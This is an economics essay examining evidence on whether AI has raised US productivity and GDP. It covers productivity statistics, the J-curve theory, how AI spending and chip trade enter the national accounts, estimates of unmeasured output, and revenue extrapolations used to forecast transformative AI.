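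According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Growth was fastest in 2023, when AI was newest. Fewer than 4% of American firms reported using AI in September of that year, and it is hard to see how so few could have raised the national figure by much.

But many employees used chatbots before their employers counted as adopters, which weakens the timing argument. Bick and colleagues' surveys imply that the time saved by late 2024 could have raised productivity by 1.1%, or about half a percentage point in each of the two years after ChatGPT's release. The same method gives about 0.3 points for the year to mid-2026. If these estimates are right, AI contributed most early on, and slower productivity growth in 2025 is unsurprising. They are upper estimates because they assume that workers turned saved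 time into output at the usual rate. Still, half a point a year would account for much of the rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%.

Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a small effect. A contribution of 0.3 points is small compared with quarterly swings of 2 points or with what AI companies promise, but it would be roughly four times the yearly contribution that Acemoglu forecast.

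Comparing industries should be more informative than comparing years, because industries differ in how much they use AI. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City bulletin, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) compared each industry's productivity growth with the share of its firms that use AI. Each additional 10 percentage points of adoption was associated with about 2 points more productivity growth a year, and adoption accounted for 19% of the variation between industries.

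That link may run in either direction, they point out, since fast-growing industries may be quicker to try new tools. They also found that adoption accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much industries contributed to the national pickup. If AI were the main cause, the industries that use it most should have gained most. But manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use AI much less. Mining's contribution also rose, from little or nothing before the pandemic to a noticeable amount.

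The pickup was also narrow. Çakır Melek and Miller added up industries' contributions from smallest to largest. The running total stayed at or below zero until they had included about 64% of the economy, so all the net growth came from the rest. They compare this with the early years of previous technologies, when a few industries gained first. Their data end in mid-2025, before the surge in spending on coding agents.

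Soto and colleagues, also Federal Reserve staff, reached a similar result by sorting industries into three groups by exposure to AI. They find that the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, has had somewhat faster productivity growth, but the three groups' trends have stayed fairly consistent over time. The gap existed before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused it. They suggest watching whether it widens.

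Highfill and Samuels report results more favourable to AI. Using their main model of the US industry accounts, they find that AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs, but the result is less robust when they change the assumed timing. The result also concerns the industries that use AI, which can benefit even if AI explains little of the national productivity figure.

The national pickup has rival explanations. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, attributes the pickup to tighter immigration policy and a sharp fall in temporary employment. Both remove workers from jobs with below-average output, which raises the average even if nobody becomes more productive. For example, if nine workers produce $100,000 each and a tenth produces $50,000, average output rises from $95,000 to $100,000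 when the tenth leaves. The argument applies to BLS's headline figure for construction and temporary staff, but not for farm workers, whom the figure excludes.

### The information sector

According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In the whole economy it rose by 2.2%. The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing.

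Productivity in the information sector has grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, compared with 1.2% for the whole economy. In the latest year, the sector's growth was about 6 points above its own average. The sector employs only 1.8% of American workers but produces roughly 5.5% of GDP, so an extra 6 points there adds about 0.3 points to national productivity growth (6 × 0.055). National growth was about 1 point above its average that year, so on this rough calculation the information sector accounts for a third of the improvement.

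That is the best support in official data for an effect of AI, though the St. Louis Fed presents it only as a possible early sign. Longer working hours would also raise these figures, because they measure output per worker rather than per hour. Building more data centres raises them too, even if no employee does anything differently, because data centres produce a lot with very few staff.

The information sector also sells AI. Annualized booked sales at OpenAI and Anthropic grew by about $60 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If statisticians class both companies under information, that increase equals around 3% of what the sector produces, before subtracting purchases from other industries. A fair amount of the sector's acceleration may therefore be the growth of AI companies, which is already known from their revenue. Any productivity gains among AI's customers would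 have to show up in other industries, such as law, insurance and retail.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase" is the second half of a theory he set out with the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new general-purpose technology is of little use until firms reorganize around it by retraining staff, redesigning processes and cleaning up data. This work costs money now and pays off later, so it is an investment, like building a factory. Statisticians count the factory as both output and capital, but they mostly don't count the reorganization as either.

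A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, each producing $100,000 a year. In the first year after it buys AI tools, 10 employees stop serving customers to work on training and process redesign. In the second year, 5 are still doing this, and the new processes make everyone else 2% more productive. By the third year, the training and redesign are finished and the productivity gain is 5%.

| Year | Staff serving customers | Recorded output ($m) | Unrecorded investment ($m) | Full output ($m) | Recorded growth | Full growth |
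|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | | |
| 1 | 90 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | −10.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95 | 9.69 | 0.50 | 10.19 | +7.7% | +1.9% |
| 3 | 100 | 10.50 | 0 | 10.50 | +8.4% | +3.0% |

Headcount stays constant, so these growth rates are also growth rates of output per worker. In the first year, the statistics show a sharp fall in productivity, even though the firm is working as well as before. They show rapid growth over the next two years, but most of it comes from staff returning to their old work. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

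TFP is also distorted because the accounts omit the firm's know-how as capital. By the third year the firm has built $1.5 million of know-how that brings in $0.5 million a year, all of which counts as TFP. If a normal return is 10%, $0.15 million of that is an ordinary return on investment, so TFP overstates the real improvement in efficiency by that amount.

For a whole economy, the theory gives approximately

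measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − (a × growth of unrecorded investment) + (b × growth of unrecorded capital)

where a is unrecorded investment as a share of output and b is the share of output that the unrecorded capital earns. Early on, investment grows fast while there is little capital yet, so measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off and the capital is at work, so measured growth is too high. If both grow steadily and their effects are equal, the two errors cancel. The statistics mislead only while firms' efforts are speeding up or slowing down.

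The formula can estimate how much growth the statistics could be missing now. American spending on AI rose from about 0.12% to 0.4% of GDP in a year, on the earlier estimates. If firms spent $3 on reorganization for every $1 they spent on AI, their unrecorded investment rose from 0.36% to 1.2% of GDP, and the statistics missed about 0.8 points of growth. If they spent $1 for every $1, the statistics missed about 0.3 points. The estimate depends almost entirely on this ratio, and nobody knows its true value.

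The theory may not apply to AI, even if it is right about computers. Retraining counts as an investment only if it later raises output, and during the dip a firm building something valuable looks the same as one wasting its employees' time. AI skills may also go out of date quickly. A firm that spent 2024 teaching staff to write careful prompts may have gained little from it once agents could do the whole task, and if every new generation of models requires another redesign, firms could stay in the dip for years. AI may also need far less reorganization than electricity or computers did, because it can work with existing software and documents. In that case there would be little hidden investment, and the weak productivity figures would be roughly correct.

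The J-curve is hard to reconcile with the claim that most firms have barely started to use AI, though defenders of the technology often combine the two explanations. The J-curve implies that statistics understate growth only if firms are putting a great deal of effort into reorganization, and a firm that has just bought some chatbot subscriptions is not doing that. Shallow use can explain why productivity has gained little so far, but it also means that firms have built up little capital to produce later gains, which would have to come from work they have yet to do.

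### Attaching a date

The J-curve is consistent with any productivity figures unless its defenders say when the strong years should come. An optimist can attribute a bad year to the investment phase and a good year to the payoff. If a good year is later revised down to a mediocre one, as partly happened with 2025, the optimist can say that the investment phase is lasting longer. The history of computers doesn't settle the timing, because the delay could be anything from a few years to a quarter of a century, depending on which purchases one counts from.

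Daly (2026), president of the San Francisco Fed, says in *The AI Moment?* that transformations take time and that central bankers should look for early indicators. Looking for early indicators is sensible for setting interest rates, but an indicator tests a theory only if someone says beforehand what reading would count against it.

The lag explanation could be tested with data through the end of 2028. Nearly a third of American workers were using generative AI at work by the end of 2024, and large firms began spending heavily on agents in early 2026. If reorganization takes two to three years, its effects should be visible by the end of 2028. By then, labour productivity should have grown by at least 3% a year for two years, TFP should have grown faster than the 1.3% a year of 2000–2007, and most of the acceleration should have come from industries that use AI heavily. This last condition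 matters most because it does not depend on the national average, which a recession or another recount of hours could raise or lower.

If none of that happened, believers could still say that the effect takes five years to appear, but they should admit that their claim had become less likely. Sceptics should also be willing to revise their view. If Frey or Slok would regard 3% growth concentrated in AI-using industries as a coincidence, their position is no more testable than the one they criticize. American executives have in effect forecast a productivity gain of 2.25% over the three years to around the beginning of 2029. That gain is too small to see in national statistics, but a follow-up survey of the same firms could check the forecast.

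### What firms' results show

If AI is raising productivity, individual firms should notice before statisticians do. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed executives, mostly finance chiefs, and found that they perceived larger productivity gains from AI than their firms' revenue and employment supported. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the gains take time to turn into revenue.

In many kinds of work, time savings can plausibly appear before measured productivity rises. Suppose lawyers at a firm start drafting contracts in four hours instead of five. The managing partner sees the change at once, but revenue per employee stays the same until the firm finds more clients to fill the spare hours or lets some staff go. It may fall if the firm bills by the hour.

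The executives could also be mistaken about the gains. In the trial that Frey cites, AI slowed programmers down, but they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. A finance chief who hears about such work second-hand could be just as wrong. If revenue is only delayed, it should arrive within a few years, which would not happen if the gains were imagined. The executives' forecasts for 2026 can be checked against their accounts in 2027.

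Research on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has found no uniform link between adopting AI and revenue per employee. Revenue per employee is an imperfect measure, because a company can raise it by outsourcing its call centre or raising its prices. A bigger problem is that "adoption" covers very different levels of use. Fleming cites work by the research group MIT FutureTech, which found that in 2025 fewer than 6% of S&P 500 companies outside the technology sector had integrated AI deeply into their business processes. Another 11% were using it in production, and 48% had an advanced pilot. Among technology companies, half had integrated it deeply.

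Because few adopters have integrated AI deeply, an average across all adopters would show little effect even if AI worked very well. Studying the deep integrators separately would be more useful, but the sample is small, and technology companies were ahead from the start. About 15% of them had integrated AI deeply by 2021, before ChatGPT, so their current success may have other causes. Fleming sees early signs of benefit among the few leaders outside the technology sector.

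Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link across the economy but gains of about 30% in two uses, customer support and software development. Both findings can be true because those two occupations employ roughly 3% of American workers. If every one of them became 30% more productive, national output per hour would rise by about 1%, spread over however many years the change took.

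Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, expects businesses to be eager to publicize productivity gains once AI begins to produce them. They probably will be, but many already have reasons to claim such gains, such as raising their share price or justifying a large software bill. More convincing evidence would be several years of accounts from a company outside the technology sector showing rising output with a flat payroll, no extra outsourcing and no unusual price increases.

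## How AI enters GDP and what the accounts leave out

When a law firm pays $100 for AI, US GDP doesn't rise by $100, and may not rise at all. GDP is the value of the final goods and services a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding household spending, government spending, business investment and exports, then subtracting imports. How much a payment for AI adds to GDP depends on who pays and where the product comes from.

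### Three payments

Suppose the law firm sells $1,000 of advice to households and buys nothing from other companies, so it contributes $1,000 to GDP. It then starts paying an American developer $100 for AI. The firm's contribution falls to $900 and the developer's rises by $100, so the total is still $1,000. Because AI is an intermediate input here, GDP changes only if the firm's output does. If AI lets the firm take on another client for $150, GDP rises by $150. If the firm serves the same clients in fewer hours, GDP stays the same but output per hour rises.

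A household that pays $20 for a chatbot is a final buyer, so the payment counts as consumption and can add $20 to GDP. It adds nothing if the household cancels a $20 streaming service to pay for the chatbot. Free use doesn't count as consumption, however much people value it.

When a company buys a $50,000 imported chip for its data centre, statisticians add $50,000 to investment and subtract $50,000 for the import, because the chip was produced abroad. The purchase itself therefore neither raises nor lowers GDP. The chip can raise GDP later by helping to provide services that the data centre sells.

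| Payment | How the accounts record it | Immediate change in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm pays $100 for AI | Developer's value added +$100, law firm's −$100 | None, unless the firm produces more |
| Household pays $20 for a chatbot | Consumption +$20 | Up to +$20 |
| Data centre buys a $50,000 imported chip | Investment +$50,000, imports −$50,000 | None |

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so most of it works like the law firm's $100. Sales to foreign customers, however, count as exports and add to GDP. Suppose a third of the AI industry's $200 billion of annual revenue comes from abroad and $15 billion comes from American consumers. If all of this revenue doubled but business customers produced no more, US GDP would rise by at most $82 billion, or about 0.25%. AI companies' revenue can therefore grow a lot with little effect on GDP until their business customers produce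 more.

### Data centres and GDP growth

Investment in computers and related equipment reached an annual rate of $384 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $146 billion in the third quarter of 2023, according to data that Soto and colleagues compiled. Spending on data-centre buildings was only about $58 billion. Constructing the buildings uses local labour, but much of the equipment is imported.

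Soto and colleagues estimated the net effect by adding up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to GDP growth, then adjusting for trade in computers. They reduced the trade figures somewhat because some imported computers go to consumers. The table shows percentage points of annualized growth.

| Quarter | Software | Data centres and power | Computers | Net trade in computers | Total |
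|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.57 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Q1 2026 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The total averaged 0.5 points in 2025, but 0.3 points of that came from software, and firms bought a lot of software before generative AI. Software also contributed 0.3 points in 2022, but only 0.1 in 2023 and 2024. Subtracting a normal software contribution of 0.1 to 0.3 points from the total leaves 0.2 to 0.4 points of growth from AI investment in 2025. Morningstar estimates 0.4.

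Some well-known estimates for 2025 are far higher because they count investment without subtracting imports. Gizmodo reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to information-processing equipment and software. Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put AI investment's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero". Estimates that subtract imports are better measures of how much the boom added to American production.

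*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to AI construction and software. But in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His figures don't separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, which would add something to growth.

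AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). A similar count in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) puts the share at 28% for the third quarter of 2026. Analysts calculated that these imports subtracted about 1.5 points from GDP growth, but the related investment would not have happened without them. Kommersant's headline, which means "Imports of AI equipment lowered US GDP growth in the third quarter", therefore repeats a common misunderstanding. Buyers also imported some of the equipment early to avoid a tariff due in December.

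Even investment that uses American labour can displace other American production. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that businesses in several regions can't find construction workers and that building other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to competition from data centres. When builders move from houses to data centres, they add to AI's contribution to GDP without adding much to the total.

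Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is rising. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment in the United States to total just under $600 billion in 2026, or about 1.8% of GDP. If it stayed at that level in 2027, it would add nothing to growth that year.

### Two estimates of missing value

In September 2025, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, but that official statistics had recorded only about $45 billion of it (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*). They started with a $400 billion rise in the revenue of American companies that supply AI infrastructure, then subtracted price increases, foreign sales of equipment made abroad, and imported inputs. The remaining $160 billion was worth about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, of which the official statistics missed about 0.2.

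According to Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*, the Goldman economists said the gap arises mainly because chips are treated as intermediate inputs, which count only when someone buys the final product. This explanation is weak for data-centre chips, because the servers that contain them are final products and count as investment. Investment in computers has more than doubled since 2023, so these purchases do appear in the accounts.

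The Goldman economists also thought investment statistics were missing about $75 billion spent on developing AI models and cloud products, roughly two-thirds of the gap. This is more plausible, because a trained model can earn money for more than a year, so the cost of developing it should count as investment. But the US accounts have counted research and development as investment since 2013, so they probably already include the researchers' pay. It is less clear how much of the computing they include.

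Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) identifies a different gap. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors to make them, and sells them abroad to companies that build servers. In a hypothetical example, Nvidia pays $10,000 for a chip and sells it for $40,000, and an American data centre buys a server containing it for $50,000. Nvidia's design adds $30,000 of value and foreign companies add $20,000.

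| Entry in the accounts | What it should be | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports, for Nvidia's design | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Change in GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The accounts record no export because the chip never crosses the American border on its way to the server maker. Nvidia's designs don't count as an export of intellectual property either, because the manufacturer doesn't pay for them. The accounts have a small category for goods that American companies buy and resell abroad, but it excludes goods that change in between, and contractors package and test Nvidia's chips before Nvidia sells them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) told Epoch AI that US customs documents contain no information on such sales.

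Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. Apple imports iPhones at roughly the price it pays the manufacturer, then sells them to Americans for more, and GDP includes the difference. When Apple sells iPhones in other countries, its foreign branches usually send the profit to the US as a payment for intellectual property, which counts as an export.

Nobody can observe the missing transactions directly, so Epoch AI estimated them from the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States, which averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025. The growth in this profit implies that official figures understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the year to August 2026. This estimate could be too high, because some chips may enter the country at cost and because Nvidia's profit can grow when it charges more for the same chips, which isn't growth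 in real output. It could also be too low, because operating profit leaves out what Nvidia spends in the United States on coordinating production.

International guidelines recommend counting these sales as exports, and a 2025 update made this more explicit. But the data are hard to collect, and critics have objected that counting goods made abroad as American exports would interfere with efforts to promote manufacturing at home. Taiwan follows the guidelines but the United States does not, so neither country's GDP includes the $30,000.

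Gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up wages, profits and taxes on production, does include Nvidia's profits. In theory it equals GDP. If GDP growth is 0.3 points too low and nothing else is wrong, GDI should grow 0.3 points faster than GDP. It grew only 0.1 points faster in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's theory predicts a gap in this direction, but two quarters are weak evidence because GDI has large errors of its own. In the first quarter, GDI was 0.9% below GDP even though it covers more of Nvidia's income.

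The two estimates, 0.2 and 0.3 points a year, mostly measure different things. Most of Goldman Sachs's gap is spending on models and cloud products, while Epoch AI's gap is profit on chips. The foreign sales that Goldman subtracted seem to include the sales that Epoch AI wants to count. The estimates also cover different periods, so adding them gives at best a rough upper figure of half a point a year.

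### An "AI GDP"

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the value of all AI computing in American data centres, including work that companies do for themselves or for users who don't pay. They use the data centres' electricity consumption and the power needs of each type of chip to estimate how many hours the chips run, then multiply those hours by the price of renting each type. The estimated value rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

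These figures don't account for better technology. Newer chips do more per dollar, so physical computing capacity grew about 3.1-fold a year while spending grew about 2.4-fold. Better algorithms also get more out of each unit of computing. The two authors assume that half of the computing goes to training and research and half to inference (running finished models), and they adjust each half separately.

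For inference, the measure is the lowest token price at each level of ability, which fell 35-fold a year. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of an answer fell about 16-fold. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year.

| | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Spending grows 2.4-fold a year | Physical computing grows 3.1-fold a year |
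| Adjustment for quality | About 16-fold a year | About 3-fold a year |
| Growth in output | About 39-fold a year | About 9-fold a year |

Korinek and McKelvey calculate a GDP for AI by imagining that all AI computers are on an island that trades with the human economy. The island exports AI services, invests in new models, and imports electricity and labour. They assume AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of computing.

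| Part of AI GDP in 2025 | $bn |
|---|---|
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

Adjusted for quality, this AI GDP grew by about 2,600% in both 2024 and 2025, or 27-fold a year.

The $250 billion measures production by its cost, not by income from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $18 billion in revenue in 2025, while Korinek and McKelvey put the value of AI services at $164 billion. Much of the difference must be computing that other companies bought or used internally, or that went to free users. Measuring by cost has the advantage of including free services, but it values an unused feature as highly as a popular one if both need the same amount of computing.

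The estimated growth of inference output depends heavily on the adjustment for quality. In Zhu's data on all models on sale, rather than the cheapest at each level, prices fell only 1.7-fold a year. With that figure, output would have grown about 4-fold a year instead of 39-fold. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that benchmark scores may be a poor guide to economic value. They also assume that each chip's rental price stays constant, which became less realistic in the third quarter of 2026, when computer prices rose at a 13.1% annual rate, according to Baker. Korinek works at Anthropic's research institute, though he did not do this research for it.

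### Whether 2,600% growth means anything for welfare

Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP is a poor measure of how much people benefit from AI. In 2023 prices, it was $31 trillion in 2025, more than the rest of the US economy, yet almost nobody would say that AI was worth more to Americans that year than their food, housing and health care combined. The figure is so high because it values AI work at roughly what it would have cost in 2023, and at those prices most people would never have bought so much of it.

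Timothy Taylor argues on his blog, Conversable Economist, that extra speed and power can be valuable up to a point and then matter less. For example, a student may gain a lot from a chatbot that can explain algebra but little more from one that can also prove theorems, even though the second scores far higher on benchmarks. In surveys, the amount people would need to be paid to give up AI also grew much more slowly, by about half between July 2025 and March 2026.

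Another reason better quality adjustment would change GDP little is that errors in measuring the AI that businesses buy as an input cancel out. Suppose statisticians miss a quality improvement and underestimate AI companies' real output by $50. If law firms bought that AI, statisticians also underestimate the firms' real inputs by $50, which makes their real value added look $50 too high. The errors leave GDP unchanged, but they make AI companies look less productive than they are and law firms more productive.

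Therefore, only AI that goes to final users can affect total GDP in this way. The table uses the spending assumed earlier and approximates missing growth as the spending share times the logarithm of the price fall. It also assumes that statisticians currently miss the whole fall.

| Buyer | Spending as a share of US GDP | Missing growth if prices fall 16-fold a year | If prices fall 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
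| American consumers | 0.05% | 0.14 points | 0.03 points |
| Foreign customers | 0.2% | 0.55 points | 0.11 points |
| American businesses | 0.35% | None | None |

The largest figure, for exports, would represent little benefit to Americans because foreign customers get the cheaper AI. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that quality improvements could have added up to 4 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025, but only if every improvement passed directly into final output. A gain that large would have roughly tripled productivity growth. Executives would surely have noticed it, yet 89% of those surveyed at the end of the year reported no effect on their firms' productivity.

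### "Dark output"

*AI Dark Output*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the strongest claim that AI has large hidden benefits. It defines "dark output" as value that AI creates but official statistics miss or badly distort. Some of it is work that people used to be paid to do. The rest is work that nobody would have paid for before AI made it cheap, such as a literature review that used to cost $2,000 and now costs $2.

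SemiAnalysis gives the example of a firm that used to buy a $10,000 human-resources service and now does the work itself with $10 of tokens. It calculates that GDP falls by $9,990, but this is wrong for a service that one business sells to another. If the firm sells $1 million of goods to households, it contributed $990,000 to GDP before the change and the provider contributed $10,000. Afterwards, the firm contributes $999,990 and the AI developer $10, so GDP is still $1 million. If the provider's staff take other jobs, GDP rises, so the accounts record this productivity gain correctly.

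The argument is stronger for households. In another example, someone replaces a $150 will from a lawyer with one made with 50 cents of AI tokens. Consumer spending on wills falls by $149.50, although the person still gets a will. Statisticians would ideally record this as a drop in price, but their price index for legal services tracks what lawyers charge, so they record a drop in output.

A similar error can occur when lawyers keep the work. If AI lets a lawyer finish a household's case in 20% fewer hours and the bill falls by 20%, a price index based on hourly rates won't change, so statisticians will conclude that the lawyer produced 20% less. They mostly value the output of government offices by what it costs to provide, so a gain from AI there may not show up at all.

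I think the most important case may be software, because coding is such a large use of AI.

Software that a firm writes for itself counts as investment, and statisticians value it mostly by what it cost to write. If an AI agent writes a program for $10,000 that would have cost $100,000 in programmers' time, recorded investment is $90,000 lower, although the firm has the same program. This may help explain why SemiAnalysis finds that software's contribution to GDP has not risen above its earlier trend, even though computing and mathematics account for 37% of the tokens in Anthropic's usage data.

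Even this gap is limited, because a 30% gain for every software developer would raise national output by less than 1%. Agents may now save developers more than 30%, but firms also sell much of the software they produce, and the accounts include those sales.

SemiAnalysis' headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could credibly take over or speed up. SemiAnalysis says the figure should be read as "exposed labor, not missing output". Most of the evidence it has collected is of AI helping workers rather than replacing them. It looked for stronger signs, such as insurers covering the risk of AI's mistakes, but had not found any.

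Work that nobody paid for before is even harder to value. A firm that didn't buy a literature review at $2,000 but buys one at $2 must value it somewhere between the two, so counting each new review as $2,000 of output would greatly exaggerate its value. If the reviews help the firm sell more, the extra sales count towards GDP. If they don't, they may still make someone's work easier, but they are weak evidence of an economic boom that GDP misses.

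### How much growth could be hidden

An omission reduces measured growth only if it gets larger relative to the economy. As an approximation,

true growth = measured growth + change in missing output as a share of GDP

If statisticians miss 5% of output every year, they understate the level of output but not its growth rate. SemiAnalysis notes, for example, that the 2013 decision to count research and development as investment added trillions of dollars to recorded output for the 1990s but raised growth only marginally, because the additions were spread evenly over time. But if the missing share rises from 1% to 1.3% in a year, statisticians understate that year's growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

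For GDP to miss an extra 3 points of growth a year for three years, the output it leaves out would have to rise by about 9% of GDP, or $3 trillion a year. That is fifteen times what customers worldwide pay for generative AI. Goldman Sachs' and Epoch AI's estimates together put the error at about half a point a year. This is significant, since it exceeds the 0.3 points a year that surveys of time saved implied AI adds to productivity, but it is far too small to hide a transformation of the economy.

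The missing value also provides little evidence of hidden gains among AI's users. Business output is roughly three-quarters of GDP, so adding Epoch AI's 0.3 points to GDP would raise growth in output per hour by about 0.4 points, from 2.4% to 2.8% in the latest year. But nearly all of that increase would be Nvidia's profit, which depends on how many chips data centres buy. They would buy just as many if investors were overestimating demand for AI, so the missing value could grow even if a law firm or hospital was getting nothing from AI.

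Epoch AI projects that the gap between official and actual GDP growth will reach almost 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, which would make official growth figures seriously misleading. If those profits fell instead, the missing share of GDP would shrink and official figures would overstate growth.

Korinek and McKelvey worry that errors in measuring AI could matter much for GDP in the future, but they don't claim that they do today. They accept earlier research that found similar errors for computers and the internet too small to explain weak productivity growth. In their view, AI could be different because it might replace workers altogether, whereas computers and the internet helped people work, so people's limited time also limited the gains.

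Large-scale replacement of workers would still show up in the statistics, though, because statisticians count hours of work separately from output. If AI took over much of what lawyers and analysts do, their hours would fall. Either unemployment would rise or they would move to other jobs, where most of what they produced would count towards GDP. SemiAnalysis reports that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI is falling relative to the rest of the economy. This might be an early sign of replacement, but it would also happen if those sectors had hired too many people a few years earlier.

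## Whether revenue growth can date transformative AI

If AI revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would be as large as today's world economy in the early 2030s. Some forecasters use calculations like this to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Many of them write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental work at least as well as people can. AGI and transformative AI are different ideas, but AI that earned a large share of the world's income would be transformative by almost any definition.

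### Three extrapolations

The calculation needs current revenue R, a target revenue T at which transformative AI would have arrived, and the factor g by which revenue multiplies each year:

years to reach the target = ln(T ÷ R) ÷ ln(g)

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts with about $20 billion of revenue at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in about six years, around the end of 2031. The group gives this result some weight but admits there is "something silly" about the method, because every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

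You and Bye start with the generative AI industry's total revenue, close to $200 billion a year in August 2026, and assume that it triples every year. The world economy is about 600 times as large, so the industry would match it in just under six years, in mid-2032. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but use it to argue that either growth slows down within six years or AI reshapes the whole economy, and that each further year of tripling leaves one year less before that happens.

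A third version extrapolates one company's revenue and sets a much lower target. Anthropic's annualized revenue was close to $10 billion at the end of 2025, after growing about tenfold a year for three years. Suppose the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. The upper limit is about a tenth of world output, and if one company earned that much, the whole AI industry would probably earn half of world output or more. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year, it would pass $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates.

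All three results depend mostly on the growth rate. The table starts from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at the end of October 2026, which was roughly $130 billion a year.

| Growth per year | Year they reach $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 4.1-fold | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 2.8-fold (pace of autumn 2026) | 2028 | 2031 | 2033 |
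| 2-fold | 2029 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 1.5-fold | 2031 | 2037 | 2043 |

A mistake about the revenue target matters less. If revenue triples every year, setting the target ten times too low makes the predicted date only about two years too early.

Anthropic has roughly kept to the third extrapolation so far. Its run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to an estimated $80 billion at the end of October. If that pace lasts through December, the run rate will end the year at about $92 billion, ten times what it was at the start. But most of that growth came before August. Since then, the run rate has grown only 2.3-fold on an annualized basis. At that rate, it would reach $10 trillion in 2032 instead of 2028.

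### Tying revenue to capability

Extrapolating revenue from past growth doesn't account for what caused that growth. If chip supplies run short, or AI starts to speed up its own development, the old growth rate no longer applies. The AI Futures Project therefore updated its main model in August 2026, adding a method that ties revenue to how capable AI is.

The model forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. An Automated Coder would not be transformative by itself, but the group expects it to speed up AI research.

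Until then, the group had estimated the date from task horizons, the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. That method is fragile. METR, the research organization that measures the horizons, points out in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing a single assumption, about whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters had also begun to notice sales. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their forecasts forward by more than a year, mainly because of task horizons, but they thought the rapidly growing popularity of coding agents might be an even bigger shift.

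The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

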